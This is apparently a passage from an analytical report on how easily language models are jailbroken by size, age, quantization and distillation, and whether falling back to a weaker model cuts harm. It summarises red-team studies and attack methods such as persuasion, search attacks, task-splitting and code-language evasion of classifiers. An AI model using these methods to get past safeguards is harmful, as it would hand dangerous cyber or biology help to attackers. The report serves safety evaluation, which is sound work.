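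Larger models also tended to be more vulnerable in a test at sizes that companies use for serious work. In *Turning Logic Against Itself*, Sachdeva, Hazra and Gurevych (2025) tested an attack that depends on the model's ability to reason about opposites. They compared smaller and larger members of several families, including the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1, on 50 harmful requests from each of three test sets. The larger models were more vulnerable by an average of about 12, 8 and 10 percentage points on the three sets. A reply counted as harmful only if both GPT-4 and one of the researchers judged it so, which makes a grading error less likely. They attribute the result to larger models' better grasp of instructions.

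Better comprehension does not explain every case in which a larger model is easier to jailbreak. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* reports that other researchers tested one attack on models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and found that its success rate rose from about 33 percent at 1.5B parameters to 55 percent at 32B. The attack adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt, and it isn't obvious why a model with better comprehension should be more vulnerable to it.

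Other results show no steady trend. HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark of models from 7B to 70B, found no link between size and robustness within model families and argued that training mattered more. *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used access to each open model's internal workings to tailor attacks to it, and found that middle-sized models were easiest to jailbreak. The average success rate against Qwen2.5 was 33 percent at 0.5B, 60 percent at 14B and 20 percent at 32B. Success peaked at 9B in the newer Qwen3.5 family and at 12B in Google's Gemma 3.

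These results don't all fit a single curve in which vulnerability rises as models become able to follow an attack, then falls as they become able to recognize it. Such a curve would explain why vulnerability rose with size in some tests of small models and fell between 7B and 70B in the twelve-model study. But Sachdeva and colleagues found vulnerability still rising between 8B and 70B. The curve also disappears in a second test from Wu and colleagues, who built attacks on the 14B Qwen2.5 model and tried them on others. The 32B model was the most vulnerable of the rest of the Qwen2.5 family. Wu and colleagues give no error bars and did not test any mechanism, so I put little weight on the exact peaks.

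The clearest sign that the attack matters comes from two models that appear in all of these comparisons except HarmBench and the one by Sachdeva and colleagues. The tests use different requests and graders, so only the order within each row means much.

| Test | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | More vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, published templates | 65.6% | 53.8% | 1B |
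| Wang and colleagues, average of twelve methods | 29.1% | 39.3% | 3B |
| Yi and colleagues, average of five jailbreaks | 7.4% | 23.5% | 3B |
| Wu and colleagues, attacks tailored to each model | 25.2% | 37.4% | 3B |
| Wu and colleagues, attacks built on another model | 50.2% | 26.1% | 1B |

The choice of grader can also change which model appears easier to jailbreak. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, sent 250 prompts to each of seven models from 3B to 14B. Their first grader searched for standard refusal phrases but missed those typed with curly apostrophes. It gave jailbreak rates of 40 percent for Llama 3.2 3B and 41 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Their second grader, a language model that assessed the content of each reply, gave 31 and 18 percent. Nobody has yet validated this second grader against human labels, and it is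 also one of the seven models tested.

Niloy and Rahaman conclude that size does not predict robustness, because their rank correlation of −0.64 was not statistically significant. But with only seven models, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 to pass the usual significance threshold. Their results lean towards larger models being safer, but the sample is too small to settle the question.

### What safety training adds as models grow

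Comparisons of finished models can't separate the effect of size from that of training, because developers train each model differently. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) trained the models themselves. They mostly used classifiers, which here sort text into two groups, such as spam and ordinary email. Even very small models do well at most of these tasks, so a failure under attack indicates poor robustness rather than general incompetence. The attacks added short strings of text to make the model answer wrongly.

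Among models not trained to resist attacks, larger ones were only sometimes more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against a model with 7.6 million parameters and less than 20 percent of the time against one with about 12 billion. On spam, increasing the model's size more than fiftyfold in one case made it easier to attack. On a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

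The models were then trained in rounds. Each round consisted of attacking the current version of the model, adding 200 successful or attempted attacks to a growing pool, and training the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from above 90 percent to below 20 percent. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, so they learned more from each example. But each round took more computation for a larger model, and so did reaching that level overall.

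If a developer gives every model in a family the same safety examples, the small model will probably be less robust than the large one. More rounds of safety training could make up much of the difference, and the total cost would still be lower than that of training the large model. A small fallback model may therefore be less robust because its developer didn't do this extra training.

Extra rounds might not protect against attacks the developer did not anticipate. When Howe and colleagues moved the added text from the end of the prompt to slightly before the end, the larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When they moved it to the beginning, no model of any size reliably resisted the attack.

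They also compared the computing power needed for attack and defence. Let D be the computing power used to train a model against attacks, and A the computing power an attacker needs to succeed 2 percent of the time. For a model of a given size, A grew roughly in proportion to D^k, with k below 1, so doubling D less than doubled A. If k were 0.5, for example, doubling D would raise A by only 41 percent. The attacker had this advantage at every size tested, but it shrank as models grew. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more computing power than defending it.

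The team ran one test on chat models, using Qwen2.5 versions that had already had safety training. They counted only requests that a model refused before the attack, and found that robustness rose steadily from 0.5B to 14B. This agrees with their account of safety training but conflicts with the results of Wu and colleagues, whose tailored attacks worked best against the 14B model in the same family. Even well-trained models therefore don't show the same size trend for every attack.

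### Quantization, pruning and distillation

How developers compress a model seems to affect its resistance to jailbreaks more than how much they compress it. Yi and colleagues compared the 1.5B Qwen2.5 model with three quantized versions, two of which used 4 bits per weight. Quantization did not clearly weaken resistance to jailbreaks and sometimes slightly improved it. This makes it less likely that quantization skewed the twelve-model study, which ran every small model at 4 bits, but the result covers only one small model.

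Pruning, which removes weights from a network, may damage a model's refusals more than quantization does. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* cites Chhabra and Khalili (2025), who found that quantization usually keeps refusals closer to the original model's than pruning does.

The largest drop in safety came with distillation. DeepSeek made one of its models by training Llama 3 8B to imitate the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. In tests by Yi and colleagues, the distilled model complied with 47 percent of plain harmful requests, compared with 6 percent for Llama 3 8B. Jailbreak success rose less, from 21 to 31 percent. Both models have 8B parameters, so size can't be the cause. Yi and colleagues suspect that the training examples taught reasoning but included too little about safety.

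Distillation does not always have this effect. A 1.5B model from the same DeepSeek series had an average attack success rate of 29 percent, one of the lowest in the survey by Wang and colleagues. A service that wants a distilled model as its fallback would have to test that particular model's refusals.

### What size predicts within one family

Within a family of similarly trained models, smaller ones usually comply with more plain harmful requests. This holds for Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, though Llama 3.2 is an exception in two of the studies. The pattern is especially strong in the StableLM family, where Wang and colleagues found that a 1.6B model complied with 76 percent of plain harmful requests and the 12B model with 19 percent. Averaged over all twelve methods, the gap was much smaller, at 68 percent versus 51 percent.

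The break-even condition is harder to meet for people who simply ask. At the StableLM rates for plain requests, the smaller model's answers would have to enable less than a quarter as much harm as the larger model's, compared with less than three quarters at the average rates. Size therefore matters most for casual misuse, where the case for fallback was already weakest.

Few companies would fall back from a 72B model to a 0.5B one, however. A more typical switch is to a cheaper model from the same developer, and the differences between those are modest. When Wu and colleagues tried their ready-made attacks on three Claude models from the same generation, the average success rate was 24.2 percent for Haiku 4.5, the smallest, 20.8 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and 17.5 percent for Opus 4.5, the largest. For Google's Gemini 2.5, the rates were 39.2 percent for Flash and 36.2 percent for the larger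 Pro. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* reports rates of 13.4 and 9.4 percent for the same two Gemini models, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The companies do not publish these models' parameter counts, and filters in their services may affect the results. But if the Claude rates are roughly right, falling back from Opus to Haiku would lower expected harm from such attacks only if Haiku's answers enabled less than 72 percent as much harm as Opus's, which would not be the case for a task that Haiku can do nearly as well.

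## Tests by age: are older models easier to jailbreak?

Older models are often easier to jailbreak than newer ones, mostly because developers have put more work into recent defences. When an independent lab attacked both models, Opus 4.8, the older model that Fable 5 actually falls back to, complied about twice as often as Fable 5. But the work on defences has been uneven, and Fable 5's successor did worse than either model.

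### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems since 2023. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. Expert testers looked for a universal jailbreak that would make each system answer requests about biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes for the older system, because it had a publicly known weakness. The newer system took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak.

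Once the testers had a jailbreak, it worked about equally well on either system. The systems therefore differ in how much effort it takes to find one, which matters most for novices, who AISI estimates would take far longer than the experts. The experts' jailbreaks also produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, so skilled attackers may avoid the loss of quality that *The Jailbreak Tax* measured.

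AISI did not name the two systems. If they came from different companies, age may explain only part of the gap. In the December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who leads the AISI team that plays the attacker, gave jailbreak times of about 30 minutes for one company's latest model and 5 hours for another's.

AISI also checked whether more capable models resist attacks better. It compared attack results from a public competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan AI to the models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The more capable models were slightly more robust, but differences in capability accounted for less than 10 percent of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). A fallback model's lower capability is therefore a weak predictor of how easily it can be jailbroken.

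AISI found that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into building and testing defences, and on which of its systems get the best defences. Companies concentrate that effort on particular topics. Davies described a model that took his team about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. An old model could therefore be a well-defended fallback for one topic but not for another.

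Later figures are sparse, and AISI had published no second trends report by late October 2026. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that Davies's team took about six hours to break the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT and get hacking tips. That is much longer than 10 minutes for a topic other than biology, which may mean that strong defences have spread. But it is a single result on a different model.

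An automated technique published in February 2026 generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Attackers keep learning after a model's release, so an unchanged model can become easier to break unless its developer keeps updating the defences around it.

### A primary model and its actual fallback

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested jailbreaks on Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026. Another AI model wrote the attacks, using a test set of 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Franco heads the security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I).

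All three models faced two kinds of attack on every request. One was a search, in which the attacking model tried several versions of the request and built on the promising ones. The other was a single attempt at persuasion, with no chance to learn from the reply. Each model faced 15,652 attempts in total. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges, each from a different company, rated the reply as genuinely harmful.

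| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Search, counting only replies | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, counting only replies | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Franco also tried fixed disguises, such as ciphers, on the two earlier models. In nearly 47,000 attempts on each, they worked only 80 times against Opus 4.8 and 17 times against Fable 5.

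Successful searches tended to succeed early, and against both Fable models more than half did so at the first of three steps. Repeated attempts at the same request are therefore not independent, so an attacker with 200 tries would gain less than the formula for independent attempts predicts.

The choice of judges changed the results. The first version, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*, used a majority vote of three judges and put the strongest attack's success rate against Opus 4.8 at about 11 percent. One judge confirmed nearly everything, so an attack usually needed only one more vote to count as a success. With the revised panel, the figure fell to 8.5 percent.

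Fable 5 remains the most robust of the three models no matter how many of the five judges must agree that an attack succeeded. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 swap places if one or two votes are enough. The judges saw only replies that an earlier automated check had flagged, so they could not catch successful attacks that the check missed. Nobody has checked a large sample of the verdicts by hand.

### Why the newest model did worst

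Fable 5.1 did worst because it was much easier to persuade. Persuasion succeeded 33 times against Fable 5 and 597 times against Fable 5.1, on the same 7,826 requests. Fable 5.1 was especially weak where a harmful request can pass as professional or creative work. Attacks on it succeeded in 45.6 percent of attempts involving psychological manipulation and 31.7 percent of those involving white-collar crime.

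Franco read a random sample of the replies to persuasion that all five judges had called harmful. About a fifth opened with a refusal or an educational framing, then gave the harmful content anyway. For example, a reply might condemn emotional abuse, then list the tactics as things to recognise. A grader who read only the opening would count such a reply as safe.

Part of the increase may come from a change in the attacking model. Franco used a newer one against Fable 5.1 because the original was no longer the strongest available. He argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success rates everywhere, but the success rate of search attacks on child safety fell from 10.2 to 5.5 percent. This is reasonable evidence that Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 differ, but it doesn't show by how much. One-shot persuasion depends entirely on how well the attacker writes its only message, so a better writer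 might help more there than in a search. Franco has not rerun the attacks on Fable 5 with the newer attacker.

Anthropic's own tests support the direction of the result. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the underlying model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than Anthropic's recent models did. Safety instructions in the system prompt, the text that a service adds to every conversation, improved the model's behaviour in Anthropic's app. Franco did not include such instructions, so ordinary users of the app may see a smaller regression.

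Neither source establishes the cause. Fable 5.1 replied to many more of Franco's attacks than Fable 5, and it rarely refused harmless requests in Anthropic's tests. A change that made it less evasive may also have made it easier to persuade. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol while also refusing fewer harmless ones.

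### What the empty replies mean

Much of Fable 5's advantage came from not answering. It returned an empty reply, which can't be harmful, to 43.9 percent of the attempts. Among the attempts it did answer, the search succeeded almost as often against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8, but persuasion still succeeded clearly less often against Fable 5.

Franco interprets the empty replies as the model declining to engage, but they could also come from Anthropic's classifiers. A model usually writes at least a sentence when it refuses, but a classifier block can result in an empty reply.

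Those classifiers were probably running, because Franco reached the models through a commercial gateway, and Anthropic offers Fable 5 without its cybersecurity classifiers only to vetted organisations, as Mythos 5. His paper is not entirely clear on this, however. He writes that he did not model production safeguards such as output filters and monitoring, but his conclusion describes the models as tested "in hardened configurations".

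The automatic switch to Opus 4.8 was probably off. Attacks involving cybersecurity succeeded 0.28 percent of the time against Fable 5 and 9.24 percent against Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 had been answering Fable 5's flagged requests, the two rates should have been much closer.

Blocking by topic can't explain all the empty replies, since cybersecurity made up only about 9 percent of the test. Anthropic's classifiers also screen for jailbreak attempts, which may account for some of the rest. Franco does not break down the empty replies by category, so readers can't tell how many came from the model and how many from the classifiers.

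With the automatic switch on, as in Anthropic's own app, the cybersecurity rate an attacker faces may be closer to Opus 4.8's than to Fable 5's, so Fable 5's low rate may be a poor basis for judging the product.

### Applying the break-even condition

The earlier break-even threshold came from the matched rates for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Falling back to Opus 4.8 reduces risk only if its answers enable less than about 47 percent as much harm as Fable 5's. This threshold falls to 41 percent if three of the five judges have to agree and rises to 60 percent if all five do.

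Counting only attempts that got a reply raises the figure to about 77 percent, which makes the switch easier to justify. But this comparison is less reliable, because the two models did not reply to the same attempts.

The threshold varies far more by topic. Both models faced the same attempts within each category, so the threshold is Fable 5's successes divided by Opus 4.8's.

| Category | Successes against Opus 4.8 | Successes against Fable 5 | Harm per answer from Opus 4.8 must be below |
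|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 134 | 4 | 3% of Fable 5's |
| Privacy | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| Crime and fraud | 167 | 35 | 21% |
| Intellectual property | 13 | 3 | 23% |
| Child safety | 161 | 77 | 48% |
| Physical safety | 73 | 37 | 51% |
| Sexual, violent or offensive content | 59 | 32 | 54% |
| Hate, harassment and bias | 108 | 87 | 81% |
| Medical, legal, financial and psychological topics | 120 | 104 | 87% |
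| Misinformation and politics | 37 | 41 | 111% |

On misinformation and politics, switching to Opus 4.8 would reduce risk even if the two models' answers were equally harmful, though 37 and 41 successes are too close to show a real difference. On cybersecurity, switching would reduce risk only if Opus 4.8's answers were almost useless to an attacker, at most 3 percent as harmful as Fable 5's. That threshold is imprecise because it is based on only four successes against Fable 5, but even ten would raise it to just 7 percent.

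The actual harm per answer also depends on the task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 gives results for its underlying model with the safeguards off. On a set of Firefox vulnerabilities, that model produced a working exploit in 88.4 percent of trials, compared with 8.8 percent for Opus 4.8. By that measure, Opus 4.8 is about a tenth as helpful, which is a large reduction but not enough to meet a 3 percent threshold. When the task was to reproduce known vulnerabilities from a description, the scores were 83.8 and 78.1 percent, so switching to Opus 4.8 would hardly reduce the harm.

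However, the classifiers probably explain much of why only four attacks succeeded against Fable 5. If so, the cybersecurity row mostly compares fallback with a blocked request. To find out whether Opus 4.8 is safer than an unguarded Fable 5, someone would have to run the same attacks on Mythos 5.

An average across all topics can mislead. Fable 5.1 complied more often than Opus 4.8 overall, which suggests that falling back to the older model reduces risk. But in cybersecurity, one of the areas where Anthropic sends flagged requests from Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8, attacks succeeded 134 times against Opus 4.8 and 17 times against Fable 5.1. For those requests, the switch would reduce harm only if a successful attack on Opus 4.8 enabled, on average, less than 13 percent as much harm as one on Fable 5.1.

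The models' worst subcategories also differed. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 26.7 percent of attempts involving phishing or ransomware and 21.9 percent of those involving exploit development, while the rates for both Fable models were at or near zero. Fable 5 was the worst of the three on misinformation in the narrow sense, at 21.7 percent. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 were both weak on child safety, so their failures overlapped somewhat.

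Franco does not report how often two models failed on the same request, so the matched rates give only a range for an attacker who can try both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. The chance of success is 5.8 percent if Opus 4.8 fails wherever Fable 5 does, and 8.5 percent if they never fail on the same request. The models have different weak points, which suggests a figure towards the top of that range.

### The model and the system around it

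Franco's results and AISI's times both combine the robustness a model gets from its training with the protection added by the classifiers, monitoring and standing instructions that the company puts around it. A new release can improve one without improving the other.

Anthropic's 400-turn test measures each model together with its safeguards. In the launch version of the test, Fable 5 resisted the automated attacker better than Anthropic's earlier public models. This doesn't show that the older models themselves were easier to jailbreak, because their safeguards differed. Most of the tasks were simple, sometimes no more than encrypting files on a remote server. On more complex and realistic tasks, Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreak of its production system.

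Anthropic reran the test in September 2026 with a revised set of tasks and eight runs per model. The attacker was a model without refusal training, and an automatic check tested whether each attack achieved its goal. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

Contracted testers from Trajectory Labs also spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 with more than 6,500 requests. They got no complete working exploit from that model alone. In ten cases, they made some progress by splitting a task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows individually. Jones and colleagues used a similar method to combine safe models.

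These results are consistent with Franco's, even though Fable 5.1 came last in his study. Both Fable models also had very low rates in his tests on cybersecurity, which Anthropic's special classifiers cover. The large regression was on topics such as manipulation and white-collar crime, which those classifiers do not target and where the model's own refusals matter more.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had a refusal rate of 91.5 percent on the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the improvement. If every request that was not refused produced a harmful answer, Sol would comply 4.8 times as often as Astra, and falling back to Sol would reduce risk only if each of its answers enabled less than about 21 percent as much harm as one of Astra's. The tests are OpenAI's own, and they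 exclude the classifiers that surround both models in use.

### Which protections follow a request

A model's refusal training affects only that model's responses. When a request moves from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, Fable 5's training to resist persuasion no longer helps, and any resistance has to come from Opus 4.8's own training.

Classifiers can still screen a request after it is passed to a fallback model, but only if the company sets them up to do so. According to Anthropic, Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguard has two stages. A probe monitors the model's internal activity and flags suspicious traffic, then a separate language model helps determine whether to block it. The second stage could in principle check any model's conversations, but Opus 4.8 would need its own version of the probe because a probe depends on the internals of the model it monitors.

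In a safety fallback, the primary model's classifier only redirects the request, so only the fallback model's safeguards can block it. Anthropic runs its narrower classifiers against chemical and biological weapons on all its recent frontier models, so they still apply after a fallback. It built the broader biology and cybersecurity classifiers to keep such requests away from Fable 5. If they also blocked the answer from Opus 4.8, the fallback would serve no purpose.

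The classifier may also fire late. In one set of exploit-writing tests, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 sessions, but only after 27 turns on average. By then the stronger model could already have done useful work. If the service passes the conversation to the fallback model, that model can build on the earlier work, and its own test scores will understate what the attacker can get.

Records of past behaviour can protect a service whichever model answers. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that spread across many requests, so a flagged request is recorded before it reaches Opus 4.8. After a rollback, users would send requests straight to the older model, and the retention rule would no longer apply unless Anthropic extended it.

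One advantage of a weaker fallback model is that a classifier monitoring it may miss fewer harmful conversations. AISI warns that an attacker can sometimes talk to a capable model in a language or code that the classifier can't interpret. A less capable model is less likely to understand that language or code.

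## What a weaker model can do once it complies

The best argument for falling back to a weaker model is that if a model can't do a dangerous task, it doesn't matter how easily an attacker can talk it into trying. Recent tests support this for the hardest kinds of hacking, but in those tests primary models and their fallbacks performed almost equally well on easier tasks.

### A network only the newer models could break into

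AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network used to test whether a model can carry out a whole cyberattack unaided. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no weakness planted for the model to find, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. Each model started on a machine with network access but no login details, and AISI told it only to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. A model with a true success rate of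 78 percent would have a 5 percent chance of succeeding in all 12 runs. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI responded to alerts. One Windows security feature was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. These conditions limit what we can conclude about real companies from the result. They matter less for comparing the models, since Sol also ran without its cyber safeguards and still failed.

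Sol is easier to jailbreak than GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's own tests. But an attacker who fell back from Astra to Sol on this network would gain nothing, because Sol couldn't complete the attack even if it complied.

Sol could still help with parts of the job, though. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, reports much smaller gaps between Sol and GPT-6 Astra on single hacking tasks. Sol succeeded 94 percent of the time on network attack tasks and 85 percent of the time on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 100 percent for Astra on both. On evading detection, the two models were practically equal, at 51 and 52 percent.

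Small differences on single steps can add up to a large difference over a whole attack. Suppose an attack takes 50 independent steps and any failure ends it. A model that succeeds at each step 99 percent of the time completes about 60 percent of attacks, while one that succeeds 94 percent of the time completes less than 5 percent. But an expert who could repair failed steps would remove most of that difference. AISI acknowledges that a person steering the model could improve the results, and it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Sol's failures on Zero Energy are therefore good evidence about attackers who leave everything to the model, but weaker evidence about skilled attackers.

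### From crashing a program to controlling it

Anthropic's figures for Fable 5 and its actual fallback model, Opus 4.8, show a similar pattern. The Fable 5 system card compares Opus 4.8 with Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with safeguards off, on four tests of finding and exploiting software flaws. In CyberGym, a model must reproduce a known flaw from a description. OSS-Fuzz covers about 830 entry points into open-source programs, and the model gets no clues about where the flaws are. ExploitBench splits the exploitation of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into 16 stages. In the Firefox test, the model receives known crashes and must produce a working exploit.

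| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 relative to Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: cause any crash | 99.4% | 95.7% | 96% |
| CyberGym: reproduce the described flaw | 83.8% | 78.1% | 93% |
| OSS-Fuzz: cause a memory-related crash | 80.0% | 61.5% | 77% |
| OSS-Fuzz: write to the program's memory | 32.4% | 18.2% | 56% |
| ExploitBench: average share of stages reached | 78% | 40% | 51% |
| Firefox: produce a full working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% | 10% |
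| OSS-Fuzz: take control of the program | 13 targets | 0 targets | 0% |

The two models are nearly equal at making a program crash, and the gap widens as the task gets closer to controlling the program.

Fallback may reduce the risk from expert attackers less than the large gap on full Firefox exploits suggests. Anthropic notes that Opus 4.8 often got partway to a Firefox exploit, gaining control of a small piece of the processor's working memory, but rarely turned this into a full exploit. An attacker who could finish the exploit without help would lose much less from the switch to Opus 4.8.

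When the automatic fallback is on, Anthropic expects a Fable 5 user to get roughly Opus 4.8's performance on hacking tasks. The classifiers fired so consistently in tests that Anthropic saw no point in reporting separate scores for Fable 5. It concludes that Fable 5 helps hackers no more than Opus 4.8 does. That conclusion doesn't cover hackers who get past the classifiers.

### The viral-shell test

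The case for fallback is less clear in biology. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic explained the broad biology safeguards partly by citing a test on adeno-associated viruses. These viruses do not cause disease, and gene therapies use them to carry DNA into cells, but the skill tested could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, supplied 1,000 unpublished variants of the virus's outer shell, and each model estimated how likely each variant was to assemble correctly. The score was the probability that a model would rank a randomly chosen working shell above a randomly chosen faulty one, so guessing would score 0.5. Each model made eight attempts under each of five conditions, which ranged from reasoning alone to training a specialised model on supplied data. The score to beat came from a simple use of ESM-2, an AI model built for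 proteins.

The announcement reported that Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models by reasoning alone. The system card adds that every Claude model from Sonnet 4.6 onwards, including the fallback model, Opus 4.8, beat ESM-2. The fallback model had therefore already passed the level Anthropic had set as a sign of notable capability.

Mythos 5 still had the highest median score in every condition. Its advantage was clearest when the models received training data from a different type of the virus, which could mislead them. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 did worse with this data than without it, while Mythos 5 scored about the same. Anthropic interprets this as better scientific judgement. That could matter a lot in a long research project, but all three models can do the task, and the difference is in how reliably they do it. The task is only an early indicator of danger, because shell assembly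 is the simplest property to predict and the virus is harmless.

The fallback model also outscored human experts on other biology tests. On virology questions that include images, Mythos 5 scored 56 percent, Opus 4.8 scored 47 percent and experts averaged 22 percent. On one of two long planning tasks, the older Opus 4.7 beat Mythos 5, scoring 0.82 out of 1 compared with 0.77. Anthropic attributes this to Mythos 5 giving shorter answers that skipped steps the graders rewarded.

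Anthropic's two danger thresholds for chemical and biological weapons help explain these results. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the higher one if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 and several earlier models as having reached the lower threshold, and judged Mythos 5 to be close to but below the higher one. It introduced the broad biology fallback because of the higher threshold, so switching to Opus is meant mainly to deny well-resourced teams help with new weapons. For known weapons, protection has to come from the narrower classifiers that Anthropic also runs on its other recent models.

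### Tasks that every model can do

Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and their report led to the export controls on the model. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could also do the tasks in the report.

Anthropic tried eight other models on the report's one exploit demonstration, and all of them could reproduce it. The company had a strong interest in this result because it wanted the government to lift the controls. It also did not report how often each model succeeded, so some may not do it reliably. Still, the result is plausible because Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 are similarly good at reproducing known flaws.

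Anthropic responded to the report by training a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time and sends the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had just found Opus 4.8 capable of the same work, so any reduction in risk has to come from that model's own safeguards.

Fallback removes the most harm on tasks that the primary model can complete and the fallback model can't. When both models can complete a task, the difference in risk depends on how often each one complies.

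Suppose 70 percent of harmful requests are for tasks that both models can do, 20 percent are for tasks that only the primary model can do, and 10 percent are for tasks that neither can do. Suppose also that the primary model complies with 2 percent of harmful requests and the fallback with 6 percent, as in the earlier example. If every completed task causes one unit of harm, the expected harm per request is 0.018 with the primary model (0.02 × 0.9) and 0.042 with the fallback (0.06 × 0.7), so switching more than doubles the harm. But if the tasks that only the primary model can do are 20 times as harmful as the others, its expected harm rises to 0.094 while the fallback's stays at 0.042, and switching cuts the harm by more than half. The case for fallback therefore depends on the worst harms coming from tasks that the primary model can do and the fallback can't.

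Weaker models can do a good deal of harmful work. To test Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic designed offensive tasks that included developing ransomware, building self-spreading malware and breaking into a target system. It made the tasks easy enough that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could complete them most of the time, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards and not a lack of ability. Opus 4.8 is stronger than both, so it could presumably do most of these tasks too.

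For such tasks, a developer can put stronger safeguards on the fallback model. Anthropic did this for a public contest run with Gray Swan, in which people attacked a version of Opus 4.8 that had nearly the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5. In about 100,000 attempts, they found no universal jailbreak and completed only two tasks, both among the simpler ones. The contestants could not fully automate their attacks or rewind after a block, so determined attackers might do better. The result still suggests that a fallback model doesn't have to be poorly defended, but the same safeguards would also block many of the honest users it is meant to serve.

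### How much models help people

Test scores measure what a model can do alone, but severity also depends on what a person can do with its help. In a study AISI reported in 2025, people without expertise used AI models to write laboratory protocols for recovering viruses. Their odds of producing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times those of a group that used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, this ratio would mean a success rate of about 54 percent for the group using AI models.

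Results differed in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with the internet alone on tasks that together represented a basic virology workflow. Only 5.2 percent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group, and the difference was not significant. Across the individual tasks, AI raised success on a typical task by an estimated factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit.

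The two results are compatible because a novice with a good written protocol can still fail at the bench through poor technique or an unnoticed mistake. For these novices, falling back from a mid-2025 model to an older one would have removed little risk, because the better model added little.

Newer models seem to help trained people more. Anthropic had six PhD biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, use Mythos 5 to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists outperformed all three teams with plant disease specialists. Expert graders estimated that the teams' 16 hours of work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. In a separate trial on harmful biological scenarios, five teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps.

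None of these studies directly measures the benefit of falling back. AISI and Hong et al. compared using AI with using the internet, and every team in Anthropic's crop exercise used the same model. The most useful trial would give one group the primary model and another the fallback. Until someone runs it, we mostly have to infer the gap between the two models for human users from tests of models working alone. Anthropic found that getting the best scientific work from a model takes considerable expertise in both science and AI, so the gap is probably smaller for novices than for experts.

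### Splitting a task between two models

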